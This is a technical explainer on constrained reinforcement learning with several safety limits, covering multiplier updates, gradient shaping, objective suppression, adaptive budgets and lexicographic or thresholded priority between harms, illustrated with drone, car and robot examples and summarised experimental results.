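Each separate critic predicts a quantity that depends only on how the agent behaves. A single critic could predict the whole score, but its predictions would become outdated whenever a multiplier changed.

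The multiplier updates also need to use recent data. Roy and colleagues updated the policy every 200 time steps in the smaller of their two test environments, but updated the multipliers only every 2,000 steps, using data from the latest 2,000. When they updated the multipliers very often with a large set of older data, the multipliers overshot, because much of that data came from earlier policies.

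The update in step 4 has a weakness when the limits differ greatly in size, because each penalty rises in proportion to the absolute excess over its limit. The delivery drone in the worked calculation has limits of 0.1 scrapes and 0.001 crashes per trip. If it always flies through the alley, it averages 0.2 scrapes per trip, which is twice the limit and an excess of 0.1. If it always takes the motorway, it averages 0.02 crashes per trip, which is 20 times the limit but an excess of only 0.019. The crash penalty therefore rises about a fifth as fast as the scrape penalty would, even though the crash rate is much higher relative to its limit.

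Suppose both penalties start at zero, η is 1 and the algorithm knows the true rates. The drone begins on the motorway, and the crash penalty has to pass 100 before the algorithm prefers the alley. The penalty rises by 0.019 per update, so this takes about 5,300 updates. A designer can shorten the delay by using the relative excess, J_k/d_k − 1, in step 4. The crash penalty then rises by 19 per update and passes 100 after six updates.

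### Ubisoft's limits on behaviour

Roy and colleagues give each unwanted behaviour an indicator cost, which is 1 in a time step when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets the largest share of time steps in which the behaviour may occur. In the Arena environment, the agent has to reach a green tile. OpenWorld is a much larger map with buildings, mountains and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air.

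| Behaviour | Limit in Arena | Limit in OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Not touching the ground | 40% | 40% |
| Not looking at a marker | 10% | 10% |
| Energy below a minimum | 1% | 1% |
| Standing in lava | 1% | 0.1% |
| Moving above a speed limit | 1% | None |

This list resembles a severity table, but it limits duration instead of the probability of an event. Indicator costs make limits easier to choose. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project with other kinds of cost, in which researchers first had to train an agent without limits to find a plausible range of values.

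To show why they wanted limits, they first tried fixed penalties in Arena. They tested seven penalty sizes for each behaviour, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

| Behaviours penalised | Agents trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Looking away, standing in lava | 49 | Two met both requirements and did the task well |
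| Looking away, standing in lava, low energy | 343 | None met all three requirements and did the task well |

A finer grid might have contained a good combination for three behaviours, but the search would have taken even longer. Even with only seven penalty values per behaviour, a grid search over five behaviours would require training 16,807 agents, while an algorithm that adjusts the penalties during training requires only one.

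Adjusting them can go wrong too. If an agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a limit, the multiplier for that limit keeps growing, and very large penalties make the policy change too abruptly. Roy and colleagues therefore normalise the multipliers, so that the weights of all the costs and the reward add up to 1:

λ_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(a_0) + e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

The algorithm adjusts the numbers z_k instead of adjusting the multipliers directly. The reward gets the remaining weight, λ_0 = 1 − λ_1 − … − λ_K, which depends on the constant a_0. Dividing all the weights by the same number doesn't change which policy is best. For the drone, dividing the weights of 15 per scrape, 250 per crash and 1 for the reward by their sum gives about 5.6, 94 and 0.4 per cent.

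They tested the normalisation by training the agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible limit, never to touch the ground, and then for another 2.5 million under a feasible one. Without normalisation, the multiplier grew until the critics' errors exploded and the agent's performance collapsed. With it, both the multiplier and the critics' errors stayed bounded.

Because the weights are normalised, the reward's share shrinks as the number of limits grows. If a_0 and every z_k are zero, the reward has half the total weight with one limit and a sixth with five. If one of those five hazards is hard to avoid and its z_k rises to 5, its share grows to 97 per cent and the reward's falls to 0.7 per cent.

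In the Arena experiments, an agent trained with any one of the five limits alone learned to meet it and reach the tile within 3 million steps. When all five applied together, the agent met the limits but failed at the task, even with 10 million steps. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that broke no limit, and almost any change that brought it closer to the tile would have broken one.

Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the tile in 99 per cent of runs. This success constraint has its own multiplier, which rises while the agent falls short. They also gave the ordinary reward either its own weight or the success constraint's, whichever was larger. This helped because the reward gives the agent a small credit for every step closer to the tile, whereas the success constraint responds only when the agent arrives. With both changes, the agent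 learned to meet all five limits and complete the task. In OpenWorld, an agent trained the same way for up to 50 million steps met all four of its limits and completed its task.

Treating success as one more constraint makes sense for a game. In a system that can injure people, the weight for finishing the job would compete with the weight for avoiding injuries whenever the agent could not achieve both. The designer could prevent this by ranking the two constraints, as the next section discusses.

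### Constraints that overlap or conflict

Several limits can slow learning even when some policy can meet them all. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024) look for the reason in the gradients of the costs. A cost's gradient describes how the cost responds to small changes in the policy's parameters, and the algorithm uses it to decide how to change them. The paper compares the directions of two gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Two constraints are redundant if their gradients point in nearly the same direction and conflicting if they point in nearly opposite directions.

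Redundant constraints make an agent too cautious. Suppose a car can change only its speed. The reward pushes the speed up with a strength of 1, while a limit on leaving the lane and a limit on high speed each push it down with a strength of 0.8. The car would still speed up a little under either limit alone, but it slows down under both because the algorithm counts almost the same danger twice.

A minimum speed, which prevents congestion, conflicts with a maximum speed. When the agent tries something new, one of the two penalties tends to push it back, so it can get stuck near its starting behaviour even if a much better policy exists. Yao and colleagues note that neither kind of constraint is a problem in principle, since averaging the gradients should lead to the best policy. Problems arise because the agent has to explore as it learns.

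Their method, gradient shaping, changes which costs influence each update of the policy:

1. Put the constraints in random order and place the first in a set.
2. Go through the others in turn, adding each one unless it is redundant or in conflict with a constraint already in the set.
3. Pick one constraint from the set at random.
4. Update the policy with the reward and that constraint alone. Multiply the constraint's gradient by the size of the set divided by the total number of constraints.

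One example is a car with three constraints: keeping to the lane, avoiding collisions and maintaining a minimum speed. The lane constraint is redundant with avoiding collisions and conflicts with the minimum speed. Suppose the other two are neither redundant nor in conflict with each other. The lane constraint comes first a third of the time. It is then alone in the set, and the algorithm uses it at a third of its strength. Otherwise, the set contains the other two constraints, and the algorithm uses one of them at two thirds of its strength.

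The collision limit therefore affects only one update in three. The order is random regardless of severity, so a limit that protects lives is no more likely to be selected than one that protects paintwork. If the car causes too many collisions as a result, the collision multiplier rises, strengthening each collision update. That may eventually correct the balance, but the method provides no special protection against the worst harm in the meantime.

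Yao and colleagues compared gradient shaping with three simpler ways to combine the costs: adding all of them, using one at random, and using only the one furthest above its limit. They started from single-cost tasks, in which robots follow a circle or drive to a goal, then added a maximum speed for the version with two limits and also a minimum speed for the version with three. They measured safety by dividing each cost by its limit and taking the largest result, so a value of 1 or less means the agent met all its limits.

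The next table shows the results for a simulated drone that flies in a circle, averaged over four learning algorithms.

| How the update combines costs | Reward, two limits | Highest cost, two limits | Reward, three limits | Highest cost, three limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds all of them | 230 | 0.84 | 312 | 1.75 |
| Picks one at random | 425 | 2.21 | 633 | 3.06 |
| Uses the one furthest above its limit | 242 | 0.84 | 314 | 1.70 |
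| Gradient shaping | 367 | 0.92 | 551 | 1.01 |

Picking one cost at random earned the most reward but exceeded a limit by a factor of two to three. Gradient shaping earned almost as much and stayed close to its limits. The rewards are higher with three limits than with two, perhaps because the minimum speed also makes the drone fly its circle faster.

The teams' figures cover 28 combinations of task and learning algorithm. Gradient shaping kept the highest cost within its limit in 15 of them, adding all the costs did so in eight, using the cost furthest above its limit in six, and picking a cost at random in three. In the other 13, gradient shaping exceeded the limit by at most 40 per cent.

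The standard method of adding all the costs succeeded in seven of 14 combinations with two limits, but in only one with three. The drop is probably not due only to the number of limits, because Yao and colleagues chose the third limit, a minimum speed, to conflict with the maximum speed. A third limit that conflicted with neither of the others might have reduced success less.

Yao and colleagues also tested a rolling ball with larger numbers of constraints. Gradient shaping performed about equally well throughout, while the other methods either learned little or broke their limits. But the added constraints only varied the speed thresholds and boundary positions of the existing ones slightly, which gives an advantage to a method that discards redundant constraints. A real severity table would add different kinds of harm, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle those.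 Comparing the gradients also takes additional computing time, which they list as a limitation.

### Reducing the reward when danger is near

Multipliers depend on averages, so a penalty that is right on a quiet road may be too small at a busy crossing. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) use a version of the CMDP that limits the expected future cost after every action the agent might take, in every situation it can reach, including rare ones.

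In principle, this needs a separate multiplier for every situation and every hazard. Objective suppression approximates them with the predictions of a safety critic, which estimates how much of each cost will follow an action. The score for an action becomes

e^(−κ(Q_1 + … + Q_K)) × Q_r − w_1 Q_1² − … − w_K Q_K².

If the critic predicts no harm, the exponential factor is 1 and the agent pursues its task as usual. If the predicted costs add up to 1, the factor falls to 0.37 with κ = 1 and to 0.05 with κ = 3, so the reward hardly matters. The weight of each cost also grows in proportion to its predicted value, which is why the costs appear squared.

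The formula has a separate cost for each hazard but no separate budgets. It does not compare any cost with a limit, because the derivation assumes that one small limit applies to all hazards and then drops it. The designer also has to choose the weights w_k in advance. The exponential factor adds the predicted costs without weights, so one expected time step outside the lane reduces the reward as much as a collision that is certain to happen.

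Zhou and colleagues combined their method with Recovery RL, in which a second policy takes over whenever the critic's risk estimate for an action is too high. They compared the combination with Recovery RL alone and with a fixed penalty for each hazard. The driving tests used Safe Bench, a set of simulated dangerous traffic scenarios. Each run ended at the first collision, so the average number of collisions per run equals the share of runs with a collision.

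| Method | Reward | Collisions per run | Lane violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 159 | 0.55 | 63 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Objective suppression with Recovery RL | 83 | 0.08 | 13 |

The new method reduced collisions by about two thirds and lane violations by about 60 per cent compared with Recovery RL. Reward fell by a third, although Zhou and colleagues describe the loss as small. The reward comes from progress along the route, so part of the gain in safety may have come from driving shorter distances. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because each method had only three training runs.

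In a second test, a four-legged robot had to avoid obstacles without collapsing. Recovery RL averaged 6.5 collisions and 0.42 collapses. With κ = 3, objective suppression reduced collisions to 4.4 and left collapses almost unchanged at 0.43. With κ = 1, collisions fell to 2.9 but collapses rose to 0.54. The rise in collapses is within the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also found that Recovery RL was extremely sensitive to the weight for collapsing. If the weight was high, the robot ran into obstacles, and if it was low, the robot collapsed in front of them. Objective suppression made the two hazards easier to balance.

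On Nuro's driving data, the method improved the collision rate by 2 per cent and harsh braking by 38 per cent compared with Recovery RL alone. A combined count of both events could make the cars look much safer, even though collisions had hardly changed. Nuro also used the method in real vehicles. Zhou and colleagues report that the results there matched the simulation but give no figures.

### Budgets that change

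All the limits so far stay fixed during training. An agent that has to respect strict limits from the start may never explore enough to find a good policy. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) starts with a loose budget and tightens it during training, which alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent maximises its reward within the current cost budget. In the second, it minimises its cost without letting the reward fall below the level it has just reached, and the lower cost becomes the next budget. If training settles at a cost above the intended limit, a third stage adjusts the policy to reduce that cost.

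They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot with eight costs, each with a limit of 2. All the methods they compared met every limit. Theirs earned a reward of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for a schedule that tightened the budgets at a preset pace and 0.81 for the Lagrangian version of PPO. However, five of the eight costs stayed near zero throughout training, so the task was hardly more difficult than one with only the other three limits.

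The second stage would need a change to work with a severity table. It minimises the unweighted sum of all costs that exceed their limits, so frequent minor events could outweigh catastrophes, as with the equal weights in the worked calculation. Dividing each cost by its ceiling would fix this. The loose starting budgets also let the agent cause more harm during training, which Ma and colleagues accept because they require the limits to hold only at the end of training.

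Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, let the budget change while the agent operates and use no multipliers. Their agent learns from recorded data instead of by trial and error. It first ignores the reward and learns the lowest future cost still possible after each action. Its state then includes the remaining budget, and it may choose only actions whose lowest possible cost fits within that budget. Among these, it learns to pick the ones with the most reward.

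Keeping track of the budget is harder than subtracting each cost as it occurs. Suppose a robot is allowed an average of 8 unsafe time steps, and a shortcut uses 4 of them. At the end of the shortcut is a door that is equally likely to be open or closed. If it is open, the robot can finish without any more unsafe steps, and if it is closed, the robot needs at least 8 more. The shortcut therefore leads to at least 4 + 4 = 8 unsafe steps on average, which just fits the budget. But subtracting the 4 steps already used would leave the robot with only 4 at the door, so it would have no permitted action if the door were closed.

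Brahmanage and Kumar instead set the new budget according to what happened:

new budget = lowest possible cost from the new state + (old budget − lowest possible cost of the action)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor. Ignoring discounting, the robot's budget becomes 0 if the door is open and 8 if it is closed. The average is still 4, so the expected total is 8, as intended. They prove that an agent that follows this rule always has a permitted action and stays within its limit on average, provided that the original limit is achievable and the lowest possible costs are correct. A run in which the door is closed still costs 12, so the guarantee has the same weakness as any other limit on an average.

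The method kept its average cost within the limit in all 38 standard tasks tested, and it beat every method in the main comparison in 16 of them. Training took a few minutes, compared with two to three hours for the others. In a test based on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, the agent came too close to another vessel in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for the human captains. It reached its destination in 88 per cent of cases.

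These tests used one cost per task, but Brahmanage and Kumar state that the method extends to several costs if the state includes a vector of remaining budgets, one for each cost. That would suit a severity table well, especially since the trained agent can adapt to a new budget without retraining. If a regulator tightened one ceiling, the owner could change one number in the vector.

However, the designer has to make sure that a single policy can meet all the remaining budgets together, which is harder to calculate than checking each budget separately. Suppose the office robot approaches a fork where the left corridor always leads to a scuffed wall and the right one to a broken parcel, and it has no budget left for either. The lowest possible number of scuffs is zero, because the robot could turn right, and the lowest possible number of broken parcels is also zero, because it could turn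 left. An action that leads to the fork therefore passes both separate checks, although every route beyond it breaks a limit.

Very small ceilings would also need a change in training. The algorithm is trained on budgets drawn uniformly between the lowest and highest possible costs. With costs of 0 or 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest is 100. If all harm is avoidable, the lowest is 0, and only one training example in 100,000 would have a budget below 0.001. A designer could draw more of the budgets from the low end.

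### How far apart the limits are

Aviation's ceilings for minor and catastrophic conditions differ by a factor of a million, and the office robot's differ by a factor of 200,000. The limits in these experiments are much closer together.

| Experiment | Loosest limit | Strictest limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues, OpenWorld | 40% of time steps | 0.1% | 400 |
| Roy and colleagues, Arena | 40% of time steps | 1% | 40 |
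| Ma and colleagues, walking robot | 2 | 2 | 1 |

OpenWorld comes closest to a severity table, since its limit on time off the ground is 400 times its limit on time in lava. Much smaller limits would be hard to enforce because the algorithm estimates each cost from batches of 5,000 time steps. An agent exactly at the lava limit would spend about five of those steps in lava, which is enough for a rough estimate. If the limit were one in a million, such an agent would spend one step in lava every 200 batches on average, and the penalty would fall after every batch without one, as it did for the drone's unseen crashes. An algorithm that works when limits differ by a factor of 400 may therefore fail when they differ by a factor of a million.

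### Comparing one budget with several

The clearest way to test separate budgets would be to train the same agent twice, once with a limit on the sum of its costs and once with a limit on each cost. The main comparisons in these papers are different. Roy and colleagues compared adjustable limits with fixed penalties, which set no limit. Yao and colleagues gave every method the same separate limits and varied how the costs influence the policy. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with fixed penalties and Recovery RL. The case for separate budgets over a single one therefore rests mainly on the mathematics rather than on these experiments.

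Safety Gym's separate costs would make such a test fairly easy. In a task with floor circles, wrong buttons and gremlins, a researcher could allow 20, 4 and 1 unsafe steps per run, respectively. One agent would train with these three limits. A second would train with a single limit of 25 on the sum of the costs. A third would train with each cost divided by its own limit and a limit of 3 on the total. In the worst case, the second agent could be in contact with gremlins for 25 steps per run and the third for 3, compared with the 1 step allowed.

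The agent with separate limits might not do better than the third agent. Yao and colleagues trained a simulated car on a task with three limits, using the standard method of adding all the costs, and the highest cost averaged 2.9 times its limit. That is almost as large as the worst overrun the inverse-ceiling budget would permit. An agent with a single budget can also miss its limit during training, however, so its overrun might be more than three times the limit. Which error is bigger probably depends on how strongly the hazards conflict, so a fair test would have to include tasks with and without conflicting hazards.

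## Putting the worst harms first: strict priority between constraints

Separate budgets only help an agent if some policy can meet them all. Suppose the delivery drone's battery starts to fail and it can land in one of two places. In a yard full of trees, it scrapes something half the time but never crashes. On a road, it crashes 5 per cent of the time but never scrapes anything. The owner applies the usual ceilings, 0.1 scrapes and 0.001 crashes per landing, to these forced landings alone. The drone can use the yard for at most 20 per cent of them if it is to meet the scrape ceiling, but it has to use the yard for at least 98 per cent to meet the crash ceiling, so no policy can meet both.

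### When no policy meets every ceiling

The drone's CMDP has no solution. Always landing in the yard causes five times the permitted scrapes, and always landing on the road causes 50 times the permitted crashes. Most owners would prefer the yard, but separate budgets rule out both policies without ranking them.

Theorists usually exclude this case by assuming that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) relies on this assumption to keep the Lagrange multipliers finite. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) also makes the assumption, and calls it mild because designers usually know such a policy. The office robot, for example, could stand still. A drone in the air or a car heading for a pedestrian has no such option.

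Without it, the penalties for scrapes and crashes both grow forever, and the reward soon hardly matters. Roy and colleagues prevented such growth by normalising the multipliers, but this doesn't settle which limit the agent should break. The drone lands wherever the expected penalty is lower at the moment, which is 0.5 times the scrape penalty in the yard and 0.05 times the crash penalty on the road. It keeps switching between the two, so in the long run the crash penalty must grow ten times as fast as the scrape penalty. If y is the share of landings in the yard, and η_s and η_c are the step sizes for scrapes and crashes, then

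η_c × (0.05(1 − y) − 0.001) = 10 × η_s × (0.5y − 0.1).

The step sizes therefore determine where the drone lands.

| Step sizes | Landings in the yard | Scrapes, as a multiple of the ceiling | Crashes, as a multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 21% | 1.04 | 40 |
| Each divided by its ceiling | 59% | 2.95 | 20.5 |
| A million times larger for crashes | 98% | 4.9 | 1.0 |

A designer who chose the step sizes only to keep training stable would also unintentionally decide how many crashes to accept in exchange for fewer scrapes.

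*Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor, 2025) proves a similar result for the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the square of each violation. If a problem is convex and its limits cannot all be met, the method converges to the solutions with the smallest sum of squared violations. The first row of the table shows this outcome for the drone. The sum gives an excess of 0.04 crashes the same weight as an excess of 0.04 scrapes.

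One response is to loosen the limits. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) search for the policy and suitable limits at the same time, with a penalty for relaxing a limit. The designer then has to choose that penalty.

Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, avoids the choice by ranking the harms. The drone first makes crashes as rare as possible, then reduces scrapes as far as it can without making crashes more likely. It therefore makes every forced landing in the yard, where it never crashes but scrapes something half the time.

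### A toy car and a pedestrian

The last row of the table suggests that we may be able to approximate this ranking by making the penalty for the worse harm grow much faster than the other penalties. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) tries this with a simulated car. It uses imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, so a neural network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions and receives no reward.

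The car drives around a closed track with a crosswalk, where a pedestrian may suddenly appear. The expert is a program that, when it detects a pedestrian at short range, brakes at a random rate between 2 and 3 m/s² until the car stops. This braking is sometimes too weak. The network learns from 1,000 of the expert's drives under two constraints. One limits total acceleration, including braking and cornering, to 2.5 m/s². The other requires braking of at least v²/(2d), where v is the car's speed and d is the free distance ahead, so that the car stops before the pedestrian.

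| Driver | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Network, pedestrian braking ranked first | 0% |
| Network, both constraints at the same level | 14% |
| Network, acceleration limit only | 31% |

A simplified case shows why giving the constraints equal rank did worse. Suppose the car is moving at 1.9 m/s when a pedestrian appears 0.5 metres ahead. To stop in time, it has to brake at 1.9²/(2 × 0.5) ≈ 3.6 m/s², which exceeds the acceleration limit of 2.5 m/s². With equal penalties on the squared violations, the best compromise is halfway between the two, at about 3.06 m/s². The car then needs 0.59 metres to stop, so it breaks the acceleration limit and still hits the pedestrian.

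To rank the constraints, Andrews and colleagues kept the penalty setting for pedestrian braking at 15 and lowered the one for acceleration from 5 to 0.33 over 15 rounds of training. By the end, pedestrian braking counted 45 times as much as acceleration. In the simplified case, the car would then brake at about 3.59 and overshoot by 3 millimetres, which a small safety margin would absorb. They prove that if the ratio between the two settings grows without limit, the method first satisfies the top constraint, then minimises the violation of the lower one, and only then imitates the expert as closely as it can. The proof assumes that the problem is convex, which neural network training is not, and that the top constraint can be met.

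With the acceleration limit alone, the network hit more pedestrians than the expert. It couldn't brake harder than 2.5, whereas the expert sometimes did. Imitation may also have contributed, because a network that copies random braking tends to learn the average and miss the hardest stops. Andrews and colleagues didn't train a network without limits, so we can't separate the two causes from their results.

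The experiment illustrates the mechanism well but doesn't show that ranking is necessary. A fixed ratio of 45 to 1 might have worked equally well, and so might the braking constraint alone, though with rougher driving. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. By the rule of three, no collisions in 2,000 test runs gives an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the collision rate per run. The bound per pedestrian encounter is weaker because not every run includes one.

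The car also had an easier task than a reinforcement learning agent would. The designers calculated the necessary braking with a formula and required it at each recorded moment, whereas an agent with a limit on expected collisions would have to learn which actions cause collisions.

### What a strict order demands

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for strict priority between rewards. The agent maximises its first reward, then maximises the second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on. If the first reward is the negative of a safety cost, the agent minimises that cost first and pursues its task only among the safest policies. This suits a designer who wants the safest possible agent but doesn't know what level of safety is achievable, because the method doesn't require a numerical limit on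 the cost.

Four possible policies for the drone's ordinary trips show the disadvantage. The ceilings are 10 crashes and 1,000 scrapes per 10,000 trips.

| Policy | Crashes per 10,000 trips | Scrapes per 10,000 trips | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 500 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 9,000 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 900 | 6 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 10 |

A strict order ranks them C, B, A, D. It puts B above A, although B causes only one fewer crash and 8,500 more scrapes. The ranking would be the same if B caused nine million more scrapes over a longer period. Anyone who thinks a crash is as bad as some finite number of scrapes will disagree with a strict order once the number of extra scrapes is large enough.

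A strict order is also sensitive to chance. If a developer counted eight crashes with policy B and nine with policy A, that difference would decide the ranking even though it would be almost meaningless statistically. Catastrophes are rare enough that samples of both policies would usually contain none, so the estimates would tie and the lesser harms would decide the ranking.

Skalse and colleagues therefore include a small tolerance, so that actions with almost the same value count as equal. For one family of their algorithms, the proof that the agent learns the right policy requires the tolerance to be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. They acknowledge that this difference is generally impossible to know in advance. A larger tolerance τ can reduce the agent's performance on its first objective by up to τ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a tolerance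 of 0.00001 could add 0.001 to the expected cost, as much as the drone's whole crash ceiling.

Experiments by Skalse and colleagues show two ways a strict order can disappoint. In a grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten was random, the safest algorithm earned no reward. This may be close to what the order requires, because any route to the goal risks entering an unsafe square. In a simulated road junction, agents trained with every algorithm collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, but learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent improves its second objective when the first is too hard, although refusing to drive might be better for a car with passengers.

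### Priority with thresholds

A severity table doesn't require any improvement below a ceiling. Priority with thresholds keeps this feature and adds a ranking for policies that break a ceiling. For each severity class, define the excess as

e_i = max(0, J_i − d_i),

so that every rate at or below the ceiling has an excess of zero. To compare two policies, the designer starts with the worst class and prefers the policy with the smaller excess. If the two are equal, the next class decides, and so on. The reward decides only if every excess is equal.

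The four policies now rank A, C, B, D. A, B and C all meet the crash ceiling, so they tie on crashes. B ranks below A and C because of its scrapes, and A ranks above C because it earns more reward. The CMDP with separate budgets would also choose A, but it would not rank B against D.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define this order formally and attribute the first reinforcement learning algorithm for it to a 1998 paper by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári. Szepesvári also wrote the blog post on constraints discussed in an earlier section. Skalse and colleagues also cite the 1998 paper as a forerunner, but their method uses a strict order without ceilings.

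A threshold is a fixed limit on a result, while a slack limits how far the result may fall short of the best possible one. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, "in 30 minutes" is a threshold and "at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest I could" is a slack. A slack can always be met, but regulators' ceilings are thresholds, which may be impossible to meet.

A designer can apply this priority order with ordinary CMDP methods. Tercan and Prabhu suggest starting with the most important limit and adding the others in turn until no policy can meet them all. For aviation's four classes, this means solving at most four problems. The designer can then minimise the rate for the first class whose limit can't be met, while keeping the worse classes within their limits.

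In the forced landings, the drone can meet the crash ceiling, but not the crash and scrape ceilings together. It therefore minimises scrapes under the crash ceiling by landing in the yard 98 per cent of the time and on the road 2 per cent. Compared with always using the yard, this causes ten fewer scrapes and one more crash per 1,000 landings. Most owners would probably prefer the strict order here, but thresholds when choosing between A and B. They could improve on both by keeping the thresholds and subtracting a moderate penalty from the reward for each crash below the ceiling. In the forced landings, though, scrapes would still be above their ceiling, and reducing them takes priority over the reward, so the owner would also have to lower the crash ceiling.

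Once the crash rate exceeds the ceiling, crashes again take strict priority over scrapes. A policy with 11 crashes and no scrapes would rank below policy B, which has eight crashes and 9,000 scrapes. Avoiding a crash counts for nothing until the crash rate passes the ceiling, and then it outweighs avoiding any number of scrapes.

Learning such a policy is also difficult. In one maze, the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The older algorithms check whether each action's predicted success meets the threshold. With discounting, only the last step before the goal meets it, so the agent ignores the bad tiles until then. Without discounting, every action meets it because the agent could still reach the goal later, so the agent may never go there.

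Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the whole policy at once. They work on the most important goal that is still below its threshold, and change the direction of each update so that it doesn't worsen any goal ranked above it. Seven of ten training runs in one maze, and four of ten in another, produced a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts.

### LexiSafe

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, apply a ranking to agents that learn from recorded data, so that the agent causes no harm while it learns. With crashes ranked above speeding, training has three phases:

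1. The agent reduces its crash cost while staying close to the behaviour in the data.
2. Among policies that meet the crash limit, it reduces its speeding cost.
3. Among policies that meet both limits, it increases its reward.

A single neural network goes through all the phases, and penalties for the costs keep it from forgetting the earlier ones. By Yang and colleagues' definition, the hierarchy is priority with thresholds, though they call it strict, because each phase keeps every policy under its limit for the next phase, not just the safest. If no policy met both limits, the second phase would still find the one with the least speeding among those that meet the crash limit, but the third phase would have no policies to choose from.

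For a single cost with limit κ, they prove that with high probability the policy from the safety phase has an expected cost of at most κ plus an error proportional to

√(C/N) / (1 − γ)²,

where N is the number of recorded steps and C measures how well they cover the situations that the new policy will meet. For example, if the policy spends 1 per cent of its time on icy roads but the data only 0.01 per cent, C is at least 100 and the error bound is at least ten times as large as with perfect coverage. The error also grows with the size of the network. The proof assumes that some policy meets the limit, so it doesn't cover the case that makes a ranking necessary.

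The bound applies to the policy before the agent starts to increase its reward. A second theorem limits how much reward the final policy loses, but neither theorem limits the final policy's cost. This gap is serious because the final policy is the one an owner would use.

Very low ceilings would also require far more data. Because the error shrinks with the square root of N, making it 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many recorded steps. Aviation's ceilings fall by a factor of 100 from one class to the next, and the error has to fall with them for the result to be useful. With several costs, the bound on the data needed for safety also grows in proportion to the number of phases.

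In tests with one cost, LexiSafe stayed within the limit on all 12 tasks. The next table compares it with LSPC-O, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which also met every limit.

| Tasks | Reward, LexiSafe | Reward, LSPC-O | Share of cost limit used, LexiSafe | Share of cost limit used, LSPC-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five speed-limit tasks | 0.79 | 0.77 | 65% | 15% |
| Seven running and circling tasks | 0.61 | 0.54 | 50% | 23% |

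LexiSafe earned slightly more reward but used two to four times as much of its cost limit. This is consistent with how thresholds work, since the agent gains nothing from being safer than the limit requires.

Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe with two costs, crashes and speeding, in a driving simulator, ranking each above the other in turn. In both cases, the agent reduced the top-ranked cost first, then the other, and then increased its reward while keeping both costs within their limits. They also tried fixed penalties, weighting crashes from 10 to 5,000 times as heavily as speeding, but none of the weights they tested produced a satisfactory policy. They show the results as curves without final figures, and don't compare LexiSafe with a method that gives each cost its own budget and adjusts the penalties during training.

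The agent could also meet both limits in this simulator. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the ranking does not affect the best policy when all the limits can be met together. The experiment therefore shows that the phases work in the intended order, but testing the ranking would require a conflict between limits, such as a car that has to exceed the speed limit briefly to avoid a crash.
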